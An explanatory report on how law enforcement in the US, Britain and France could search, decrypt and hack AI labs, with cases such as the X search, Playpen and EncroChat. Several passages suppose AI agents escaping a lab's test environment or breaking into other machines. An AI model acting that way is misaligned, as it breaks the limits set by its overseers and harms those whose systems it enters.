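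A company can ask a federal court to order the return of seized property. The court may let the government keep a copy of the data, which could matter more to an AI lab than the machines. The law on how long officials may keep copies is unsettled. In 2003 army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives while investigating the accountant's clients, and kept files unrelated to those clients. More than two years later, investigators got a new warrant and searched the same copies for evidence against the accountant. An appeals panel ruled in 2014 that this violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2016 the full court allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether keeping the files was lawful.

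### Messages with lawyers

Police normally may not read a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. At an AI lab, these exchanges are likely to be scattered through ordinary chat channels, because in-house lawyers discuss product launches and safety incidents there with other staff. Police who copy the whole chat archive would therefore copy these exchanges too.

In the United States, a filter team of agents and prosecutors who are not working on the case usually reviews the seized material first. The team searches for lawyers' names, sets aside anything that might be privileged, and passes the rest to the investigators. The company can object, and a judge settles disputes. Adding a lawyer to an engineers' discussion doesn't make it privileged, and privilege doesn't cover advice sought in order to commit a crime.

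Defence lawyers dislike filter teams because their members work for the same government as the prosecutors, and an investigator can't forget a privileged message that gets through by mistake. One appeals court largely agreed in 2019, holding that a filter team could not take over the judge's job of deciding which of a Baltimore lawyer's emails were privileged. Agents had taken about 52,000 of them, nearly all unrelated to the client under investigation. Another appeals court accepted a filter team in 2021, in a case where the companies' own lawyers could review the material first. A judge can also appoint an outsider to sort the material, as one did after the FBI searched the office of Donald Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen in 2018.

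If a lab's lawyers commission an inquiry into why an agent broke out of its test environment, the report may well be privileged even though the logs it describes are not. Investigators may then have to work out for themselves, from the logs, what the company already knows.

### Passwords and the right to silence

Encryption can make a perfect copy useless, so police may want a court to order someone to unlock it. In the United States, the court's power to do this depends on whether the order is directed at a person or a company.

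The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. Stating a password reveals something in a person's mind, so courts generally treat it as testimony. Entering the password without saying it is harder to classify, because it still shows that the person knows it and probably controls the device. Prosecutors respond with the "foregone conclusion" doctrine from *Fisher v. United States* (1976), arguing that if the government already knows these facts, the person reveals nothing new by confirming them.

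State supreme courts have disagreed about whether a suspect can be made to reveal a password. Pennsylvania's refused to require it in 2019, while New Jersey's allowed it the following year. Courts have also disagreed about fingerprints. Many judges regard pressing a thumb to a phone to unlock it as a physical act, like giving a blood sample, but a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2025 that it was testimony.

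A company can't use the right against self-incrimination to resist a decryption order or a subpoena for its emails. The collective-entity rule, which goes back to *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), denies this right to companies and most other organisations. The Supreme Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and must be able to check whether they have abused their powers. Staff hold company records on the company's behalf, so they can't use the right to withhold them either.

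In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied this rule to a man who ran two small companies and was the only shareholder of one. He had to hand over their records even though doing so might incriminate him personally, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had handed them over. The majority worried that letting people in his position refuse would badly damage the prosecution of white-collar crime. Four justices dissented, arguing that the rule used a legal fiction to make a man give evidence against himself.

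A court could therefore order an AI lab to decrypt its checkpoints, and fine it for contempt if it could comply but refused. This should usually work, because large companies tend to manage their keys centrally and several administrators can grant access. Getting access is harder when the only person who knows the passphrase is the engineer who encrypted the files. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official didn't have to testify about where missing union records were, because that would have forced him to incriminate himself from his own knowledge. The engineer could make the same argument against saying the passphrase aloud. Prosecutors could try to overcome that argument by promising not to use the act of unlocking the files against the engineer.

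European law is tougher on individuals. In Britain, police can serve a notice requiring someone to decrypt data or hand over a key, if they have the right permission, usually from a judge. Anyone who refuses can be jailed for two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images. In France, a person who knows the key to encryption that may have been used in a crime can get three years in prison and a €270,000 fine for refusing to hand it over.

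### The search of X in Paris

The best-documented police search connected with a major AI model took place at X, Elon Musk's social network, whose users can generate text and images with the Grok chatbot. The inquiry initially concerned X's algorithm. In January 2025 a member of parliament and a senior official each submitted a report to the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office (2025), alleging that the algorithm was being used for foreign interference. That July the prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, to investigate. Musk denied the accusations and called the case politically motivated.

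Prosecutors later added claims that Grok had produced Holocaust denial in November 2025 and sexual deepfakes of women and minors in January 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France prosecutors investigate X over algorithm manipulation and Grok-generated harmful content*. X said it acted against illegal content, and it restricted some of Grok's image functions.

On 3 February 2026 the gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's French offices, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced the search the same day. It also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called in employees during the week of 20 April. The interviews were meant to let the managers explain their position and any "compliance measures envisaged", according to a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's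 *X's Paris HQ raided by French cybercrime officers over Grok chatbot* (2026).

According to the law firm DDG, the search targeted data on content moderation, technical information on the ranking algorithms, material linked to Grok and internal documents. Europol sent a specialist analyst, and according to Agence Europe's *Europol supports French authorities in investigation against social network X* (2026), the aim was to analyse Grok's AI algorithms. That could equally mean the model itself or the filters and instructions around it.

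There is no public record of officers obtaining Grok's code or weights, and no particular reason to think a French sales or policy office would have kept them. Investigators may not need them, because any user can see what Grok produces by prompting it, and moderation records and internal messages are more likely to show how quickly managers acted on the deepfakes.

The search could not compel the managers to attend. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend on 20 April, and prosecutors said that this would not stop the investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). In March the prosecutors had also sent two reports to American authorities, one to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, about possible market manipulation.

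On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers under French law. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) says the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. If any of these parties ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. X has called the search political. Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book planned for publication in September, which may have given X some support for that argument.

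On the day of the search, AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reported that Britain's privacy regulator had also opened formal investigations into how X and xAI handled personal data when developing Grok.

### The disputed raid on Megaspeed

The other case was about hardware, and the search may not have happened. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips. American investigators wanted to know where the chips had gone, because US law restricts their export to China. The FBI can't search premises in Indonesia on its own authority, so it asked the Indonesian police for help.

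The original account, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 16 November 2026), relies on a senior Indonesian official who was not authorised to speak and did not want to be named. The official said detectives searched Megaspeed's Indonesian unit earlier that year and found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no AI chips. Investigators believed that most of the hardware had gone to Indonesia and that much of it had then travelled on to China, possibly by private jet.

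The next day Indonesia's police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, confirmed the FBI's request but denied that any search had taken place. *Kapolri Akui Ada Permintaan dari FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed* (Yunizar, 2026) quotes him as saying that detectives were still looking into the matter. *Ramai Dikabarkan Digeledah FBI, Kapolri Bongkar Fakta Sebenarnya soal Kantor Megaspeed* (Simbolon, 2026) reports the same denial.

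The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The anonymous official gave specific details, such as the unopened racks, but the chief was speaking on the record about their own force. Officers may have inspected the site without formally searching it, though neither side has said so. The location is also unclear. Soeriaatmadja found that the unit worked from another company's office at its registered address in Jakarta, where it was not on the tenant list, and that it also rented space in an industrial estate 45 kilometres away.

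Neither account mentions model code or weights. The FBI wanted to trace chips, so even an empty rack is evidence, although it can't show where the chips are now.

American prosecutors have since brought a case that relies on the paperwork. On 8 December they announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national accused of using front companies to coordinate illegal shipments to China for Megaspeed and Chinese firms. The server maker Super Micro Computer had suspended dealings with Megaspeed in February 2025 over compliance concerns. The indictment alleges that Shao and others then supplied false addresses for the servers, according to AFP's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* (2026).

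## How does lawful hacking work, and who can authorise it?

Officers who search a building alert the people inside, and they need to know where the building is. Lawful hacking can avoid both problems.

No police force is known to have hacked an AI project. Courts have worked out the law in cases about child abuse websites, criminals' phones and infected office servers, and an AI lab doesn't closely resemble any of these.

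### From target to evidence

Investigators first have to describe the target precisely enough for a judge to approve it. The target might be one engineer's laptop, or every computer that logs in to a certain website. To get in, they may get the user to open a link, use a lawfully obtained password, get help from the company that runs the service, or exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the computer's owner did not permit. If they keep the flaw secret to use it again, everyone else with the same software stays exposed.

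Once inside a device, investigators should collect only what the warrant lists. In the first publicly reported American court case involving lawful hacking, in 2007, the government wanted to identify a Myspace user who had threatened to bomb a high school. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) reports that the warrant covered the computer's network address and similar details but expressly excluded the content of messages. Some police hacking tools can do much more, such as copy files or record through a laptop's camera without switching on its warning light.

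Agents should stop and remove their software once they have what the warrant covers or their time runs out. To preserve the evidence, they keep an untouched copy and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. They also need a record of every command they sent, because the defence may argue that the police changed or planted evidence.

### Which American judge can approve it?

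Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could generally approve searches only within the judge's own district, one of 94 in the country. The rule made exceptions for terrorism investigations, tracking devices, property that might be moved, and American territories and diplomatic premises, but none covered a computer whose location was unknown.

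In 2013, Judge Stephen Smith of the Southern District of Texas refused to let agents hack a computer that someone had used for bank fraud and identity theft (*In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*). The agents wanted to copy its records and have it take photographs and report its location for 30 days. Smith refused because they couldn't show that the computer was in the district and hadn't explained how they would find it without hacking innocent people's computers.

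The Justice Department asked for a new rule that September. Since 1 December 2016, a judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred has been able to approve a remote search outside that district in two situations:

1. Someone has used technology to conceal which district the computer or data is in.
2. Officials are investigating a crime of damaging computers, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

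The second situation is meant for botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls. Agents would otherwise have to file almost identical applications in every district with an infected machine.

Most of the 44 written comments opposed the proposal. Critics said that nobody could describe a computer at an unknown location as precisely as the Fourth Amendment requires, and that people who used privacy software for ordinary reasons would become targets. Many wanted safeguards like those for wiretaps. Raggi (2015), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules*, replied for the committee that the change affected only which court could hear a warrant application. Agents would still need probable cause, and they were already carrying out remote searches when they knew which district the computer was in. If someone hacked the New York Stock Exchange from behind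 anonymising software, no judge in the country could have considered a warrant application under the old rule.

One committee member voted against the proposal and thought the change was more than procedural, because judges would decide about people's most private information without hearing from the other side. The member thought Congress should consider that first. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block the new rule, but Congress didn't pass them. The committee described the text correctly, but its critics were also right that it would lead to searches that judges could not approve before.

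An ordinary AI lab with a known address fits neither situation, because it hasn't hidden its computers and nobody has damaged them. But the FBI wouldn't need the new rule, because agents could apply to a judge in the district where the computers are. If the lab's offices were in San Francisco and its compute cluster in Texas, agents would normally need a warrant from each district. Cloud storage is harder, since a provider may move files between regions. Agents who don't know where the files are would struggle to argue that someone had "concealed" them.

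The first situation would fit a thief who offered stolen model weights from an anonymous server. The second might fit AI agents that escaped from a lab and broke into machines around the country, as long as the FBI wanted to enter the machines the agents had damaged and not the lab's own. Even then, a company could argue that there was no such crime, because no person had intended the break-in. Prosecutors would answer that they can't know this until they have investigated. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

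To capture chat messages as staff send them, agents would need a wiretap order as well.

### One warrant, 8,000 computers

The biggest test of the old rule came from Playpen, a child sexual abuse website with more than 150,000 accounts that ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. According to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a foreign police agency told the FBI in December 2014 about an American address associated with the site. Agents seized the server in February 2015 and kept the site running for about two weeks from a government building in Virginia.

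A magistrate judge in eastern Virginia approved a single hacking warrant. When a user logged in, the site sent software that made the user's computer report its real network address, its operating system and a few other identifying details. Agents could then use the address to get the customer's name from the internet provider and apply for an ordinary warrant to search the home.

The FBI hacked more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries this way. *Relying on Good Faith*, a law-journal article, reports that one of them, belonging to Bryan Henderson, was in California, nearly 3,000 miles from the judge who issued the warrant. It also says courts almost unanimously found that the warrant violated Rule 41. The few trial judges who upheld it treated the software as a tracking device that users had picked up on a virtual visit to Virginia.

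Judges disagreed more about how much the mistake mattered. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Henderson* (2018) that a warrant for a search beyond the judge's territory was void under the Fourth Amendment. The Second Circuit left that question open in *United States v. Eldred* (2019). Some trial judges threw out the evidence, but the First Circuit noted that two other appeals courts had reversed such orders.

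By August 2019, eleven federal appeals courts had ruled on the warrant, and all let prosecutors use the evidence. They relied on the good-faith exception for faulty warrants, reasoning that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct and that the magistrate had made the mistake in this case. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Aligns With Other Circuits* (2018), the Ninth Circuit added that excluding the evidence would deter nothing, because the amended Rule 41 now allowed such searches.

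In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Henderson's public defenders, Kalar and Fakhoury (2019), asked the Supreme Court whether good faith could excuse an "obvious, systemic and deliberate mistake". The question is fair because the Justice Department had lost in Texas and asked for a new rule well over a year before it applied for the Playpen warrant, so its lawyers knew there was a problem. But a magistrate had signed the warrant, and several trial judges later thought it valid. The Supreme Court never took up the issue, so an AI company could prove that the FBI had hacked it unlawfully and still see the evidence used in court.

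The government had more trouble with secrecy. Jay Michaud, a defendant in Washington state, asked for the full code, including the exploit used to break into his computer. Judge Robert Bryan decided that the defence had a right to examine it and that the government had a right to keep it secret, so in May 2016 he excluded the evidence. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the case to avoid disclosing the exploit, asking for a dismissal that would let them bring the charges again if the code stopped being secret. Other judges refused similar requests because they thought defendants could check the collected data without seeing how the FBI got in.

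### Deleting code from victims' machines

In the Playpen operation, the FBI only collected information. Since 2021 it has also used warrants to change private computers, usually ones belonging to victims.

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) describes how the FBI copied each of one group's remaining web shells, then deleted it by sending the server a command through the shell itself. Agents didn't repair the flaws or look for other malicious code. They tried to notify the owners by email.

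A larger operation targeted PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had spread. French police and Sekoia.io, a French security company, had found a way to make it delete itself. The FBI first tested the commands to check that they didn't disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. It then obtained nine warrants, starting in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that officials were able to delay telling the public until January 2025. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

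On 12 November, the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that officials had removed another malicious program, Gootloader, from more than 100 servers, some of them hosting ordinary websites. Criminals had used it in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

The legal theory is that malicious code is a tool of crime, so agents may seize it by copying it and deleting the original. Few computer owners would object to losing the code. But agents enter the computers of people they don't suspect of a crime, usually without asking permission, and a faulty command could stop a hospital's email.

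The theory might extend to stolen model weights, since police can seize stolen property. Agents could perhaps copy the weights from a thief's server and then delete them there, although no court is known to have approved this. The theory would not easily extend to stopping a lab's own training run. The lab's code and weights are its lawful property, and a search warrant does not give officials a general power to shut down a business they consider dangerous. They would need another legal basis, such as a court injunction.

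### British and French hacking warrants

American judges have had to apply a rule written for physical searches to hacking. Britain's Parliament legislated for hacking specifically in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which police need a targeted equipment interference warrant. A chief constable, or the head of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates organised crime, decides whether to issue it. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision before the warrant is issued.

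The warrant must normally be proportionate and necessary to prevent or detect serious crime. It can cover the equipment of a named organisation, so one warrant could in principle reach every computer an AI lab owns. It can also cover many people's equipment if they are all part of a single investigation or operation, which lawyers call a thematic warrant. Only the intelligence agencies can get bulk equipment interference warrants, which reach much further.

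British law is unusual in that prosecutors generally can't use messages that officials intercepted in transmission, because Parliament wanted to protect the technique for intelligence work, but they can use messages that police took from a device's storage under an equipment interference warrant. The timing of collection therefore matters, and a message on a lab's chat system could pass from transmission to storage within seconds.

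Since 2011, French law has allowed investigators to hack systems for a limited list of serious offences linked to organised crime. *EncroChat* (Lannier, 2026) describes the safeguards. A judge must give written reasons and specify the offence, the system and the duration. Investigators must write reports on the installation, seal the data, and keep private material unrelated to the offence out of the case file.

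| | United States | Britain (police) | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A magistrate judge | A chief officer, then a Judicial Commissioner | The liberty and custody judge, or an investigating judge |
| Main test | Probable cause and particularity | Necessary for serious crime, and proportionate | A listed serious offence, with written reasons |
| Time limit | Normally 14 days to carry out the search | Six months, renewable | One month or four months, renewable up to two years |
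| Messages in transmission | Separate wiretap order | Separate interception warrant, and normally no use in court | Same authorisation, according to France's highest criminal court |

### EncroChat

All of these laws applied in the case of EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones, largely to criminals. Its servers were in Roubaix, France. A joint French and Dutch team installed software on the phones and collected messages from 1 April to 11 June 2020. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024) reports more than 66,000 handsets in circulation, in 122 countries. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a French lawyer and a digital-rights campaigner, write that police collected messages from 32,000 users. The operation led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million.

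The French judge had authorised the capture on 30 January 2020 for one month. France's Court of Cassation later held that the month began only when the software became operational, on 1 April. In January 2025, it also held that the operation was targeted enough, even though it covered every EncroChat user.

French defendants couldn't find out exactly how the police had captured the EncroChat messages, because the method was a defence secret. The Constitutional Council accepted this secrecy in 2022, citing other safeguards, including a certificate in which the head of the technical unit vouches for decrypted results. The Court of Cassation then decided that the certificate wasn't required for EncroChat, since investigators had captured the messages in readable form and never had to decrypt them, which left the defence with even less to check.

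In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in *A v R* (2021) that prosecutors could use the messages because the software had copied them from storage on the phones. If police had taken them in transmission, the messages would have been inadmissible.

Defendants also challenged the NCA's warrant. The agency had revoked its first warrant because it didn't properly explain the operation's intended effect, and got a second on 26 March 2020. The defendants argued that the second was really a bulk warrant, because the agency expected to reach 9,000 people and named none, and that the NCA had no power to obtain one. They also said the NCA had not been candid with the Judicial Commissioner. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected both arguments in *SF and Ors v NCA* (2023). The NCA had maintained that only criminals used EncroChat. An agency briefing on 7,407 British phones listed 294 with no clear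 link to crime, but 173 of those had no content.

The German cases raised the question of whether one country must check how another did its hacking. German law would have required a judge to order the hack, and a court in Berlin doubted that German prosecutors could simply ask France for the results. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EncroChat* (2024) gave three main answers:

- A prosecutor may request evidence that another member state already has, if the prosecutor could request the same transfer between two domestic cases. The conditions for doing the hacking in the first place don't apply again.
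- A country that infiltrates devices in another member state to gather communications must notify that state, which can object if its own law wouldn't allow the measure.
- A criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a decisive influence on the findings of fact.

This didn't settle whether the evidence was admissible. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted EncroChat data in 2022, but Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible* reports that the Berlin court later rejected it. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly describes a Swiss ruling that excluded hacked phone data because the police had infringed Swiss sovereignty.

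The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg declared a British complaint against France inadmissible because the applicants hadn't first used the remedies available in French courts. Lannier doubts that foreigners could easily have found those remedies, and points out that neither European court has yet decided whether the hack itself was proportionate. In November 2025 the Strasbourg court put questions to the parties in another EncroChat case, *Silgir v. Germany*.

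The reasoning in these cases only partly applies to an AI lab. Courts accepted a hack of every EncroChat user largely because almost all of them seemed to be criminals, whereas most of a lab's staff and customers would be innocent. The duty to notify other countries concerns gathering communications, so it's unclear whether it would apply if French police copied model weights from a server in Germany. Germany could still complain about a breach of its sovereignty.

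### What would be different about an AI project?

A lab may keep its most valuable model weights on a network that isn't connected to the internet, so police couldn't reach them remotely. Officers would have to enter the building secretly to install something, or get an employee to help. French law expressly allows secret entry for this purpose. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the US Supreme Court accepted that agents with a wiretap order could enter premises secretly to plant a microphone, and a judge might extend that to installing software. An employee who copies files at the FBI's request is acting for the government, so the agents would generally still need a warrant.

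Even on a connected network, model weights are hard to copy. A trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes, which would take 44 hours to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and a competent security team should notice the transfer. Access logs, messages and encryption keys are much smaller, so hacking is better suited to finding out who opened a file than to copying it.

A cloud company may run several customers' jobs in the same data centre, sometimes on the same machine, and investigators' software with control of the whole machine could expose all of those customers' data. An American warrant would have to limit the search to one customer's data. The other customers might never hear about the search. When the Rule 41 committee considered who should receive notice of a remote search, it compared the question to a search of the Chicago Board of Trade, where officials could notify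 the Board alone and not every customer whose information was in its files.

The cloud company can usually separate one customer's files far more safely than a hacker can. British officials must consider whether a less intrusive method would work, so they would have to explain why they hadn't asked the provider for the files. American agents have to show that less intrusive methods wouldn't work when they apply for a wiretap, but not when they apply for an ordinary search warrant. A judge could still reasonably ask why they hadn't gone to the provider, and the best answer would be that the provider was itself a suspect or was likely to warn the lab.

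Hacking could also damage a training run. Thousands of chips work in step during training, and one failed server can halt them all. The lab would then lose any work since the last checkpoint. The FBI could test its PlugX commands on ordinary Windows computers in advance, but a lab's training system is largely custom-built, so agents would have nothing similar to test their commands on.

A crash would be obvious, but if police software changed a setting or corrupted part of the training data, the training run might continue and produce a slightly different model. The lab might not discover the change until much later, if at all.

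That would be a serious problem in court if the case was about how the model behaved. Suppose prosecutors accused a lab of ignoring signs that its AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. If police had been inside the training cluster that same week, the lab's lawyers would ask whether the police software had caused the behaviour or altered the logs. Prosecutors could answer only by disclosing how the software worked, which they refused to do in Michaud's case. The lab's backups or old checkpoints would be safer evidence, because police can copy them without touching the machines doing the training.

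## Does lawful hacking make AI labs and everyone else less secure?

When police keep a software flaw secret so that they can hack with it, the software's maker can't repair it, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service may find it too. The main alternative is for governments to order companies to build in access for officials. Much of the dispute is about which method does less damage.

### Existing flaws or built-in access

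In the early 2010s the FBI wanted Congress to extend CALEA, the law that requires phone networks to be ready for wiretaps, to internet services. Four computer scientists opposed this in *Going Bright* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2013), warning that such a mandate would create considerable security risks. Their longer paper, *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014), argued for using existing security flaws instead.

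They reasoned that all large programs contain flaws their makers haven't noticed. Police can use one of these flaws to enter a suspect's device and read messages there, before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them, without adding a weakness to anyone's software. A built-in wiretap adds code to every copy of a product solely to let an outsider in, and attackers know it's there. As Open Rights Group's *bug a boo* notes, intruders have already exploited such systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials said Chinese hackers had broken into US phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

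Hacking takes skilled work for each new target, so police have a reason to save it for serious cases. Built-in access takes little extra work to use on one more person.

The obvious objection to lawful hacking is that it gives the state a reason to leave flaws unrepaired. An agency that has paid a million dollars for a way into a phone loses its investment when the maker fixes the flaw. The agency may also be buying from brokers who supply criminals, or from spyware firms whose customers have targeted journalists. Bellovin and colleagues, who raised the problem themselves, wanted police normally to report a flaw to the maker when they found or bought it, and to use it in the weeks or months before the repair reached the suspect's device.

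Their argument depends heavily on that rule, but no US statute imposes it. Prosecutors in the Playpen case dropped charges against one defendant rather than reveal their exploit, even though Mozilla had asked to see it in case it affected Firefox.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

American agencies make these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests at stake. The current rules are in a November 2017 White House charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published it amid concern about the hoarding of vulnerabilities, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools.

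The best known of those tools was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA, the US electronic spying agency, had reportedly used it for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The next month, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The US government later blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, so the victims were people who hadn't installed it. Their delay contributed to the damage, as did the NSA's decision not to tell Microsoft about the flaw for years.

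The process works roughly like this:

1. An agency finds or acquires a flaw that is "newly discovered" and "not publicly known", and sends the details to the NSA, which acts as secretariat.
2. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. The interested agencies try to agree. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if necessary.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

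Threatpost lists the board's members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce, along with the CIA and the FBI. EPIC adds the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The members consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or gathering evidence, and consider whether agencies have another way to get the same information. They also take into account relations with companies and allies.

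Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows for agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers that restrict what the United States may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to open the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It didn't buy the technical details, and then said it had too little information to submit the flaw for review. An agency can therefore avoid review through the terms on which it buys a tool.

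The public knows little about the results. In ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023, ten of them after reconsidering decisions from earlier years. ODNI didn't know how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified report to Congress's intelligence committees must also include how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded from it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of the total or a small part. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

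The process also has a weak legal basis. "This is policy not law," a critic, Wilson, says in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), adding that any administration could easily change it. Congress has since required annual reports but hasn't told the board what to decide.

### Ordering a company to keep a way in

Britain can also require communications companies to maintain the ability to help with warrants, the method that Bellovin and colleagues opposed. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can impose this requirement through a technical capability notice, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Officials still need a separate warrant or other authority to obtain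 anyone's data. The company must not reveal the notice without permission.

The best-known notice went to Apple and concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups on users' devices, so that Apple can't read the data even if it receives a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and brought a claim against the government. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But on 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September.

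Apple's first claim ended after what the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second in July 2026. The government argued that even confirming that a notice existed would harm national security. On 19 November the tribunal rejected that argument and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Two members of the US Congress said Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

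The contents of the notice remain unpublished, and the tribunal hasn't yet considered whether it is lawful. A full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Privacy International has brought a parallel case with Liberty and two other claimants, which it describes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Users outside Britain could still switch on Advanced Data Protection on 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

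The most relevant European ruling is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this for end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read, without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, complained to the court.

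The judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it meant weakening security for all users. They also pointed to investigative methods that would leave everyone else's encryption intact. Hacking a suspect's phone is an obvious candidate, although the court didn't give police general permission to do it.

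British tribunals must take such rulings into account. The government can argue that Britain has judicial approval and separate warrants, whereas Russian law let the security service access messages with few safeguards. That difference is real, but it doesn't resolve the court's objection to weakening everyone's encryption. Much will depend on what the notice requires Apple to do.

It is less clear whether an AI company could receive a notice. The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly, and a firm that lets British users store chatbot conversations might qualify. Most chatbot companies can already read those conversations, so a notice would probably concern how they deliver data. The greater risk would be a notice requiring an AI or cloud company to keep a permanent route into its computers for equipment interference.

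### What AI changed in 2026

Bellovin and colleagues wrote when finding a useful software flaw took rare human skill. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 93,450 software flaws were published in 2026 by 9 November. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered can let an attacker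 run code on a machine remotely, an ability police would also want.

Repairs haven't kept up with the discovery of flaws. Since April 2026 Anthropic has used its Mythos models to look for flaws in widely used software through a programme called Project Glasswing, and it publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source projects. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed.

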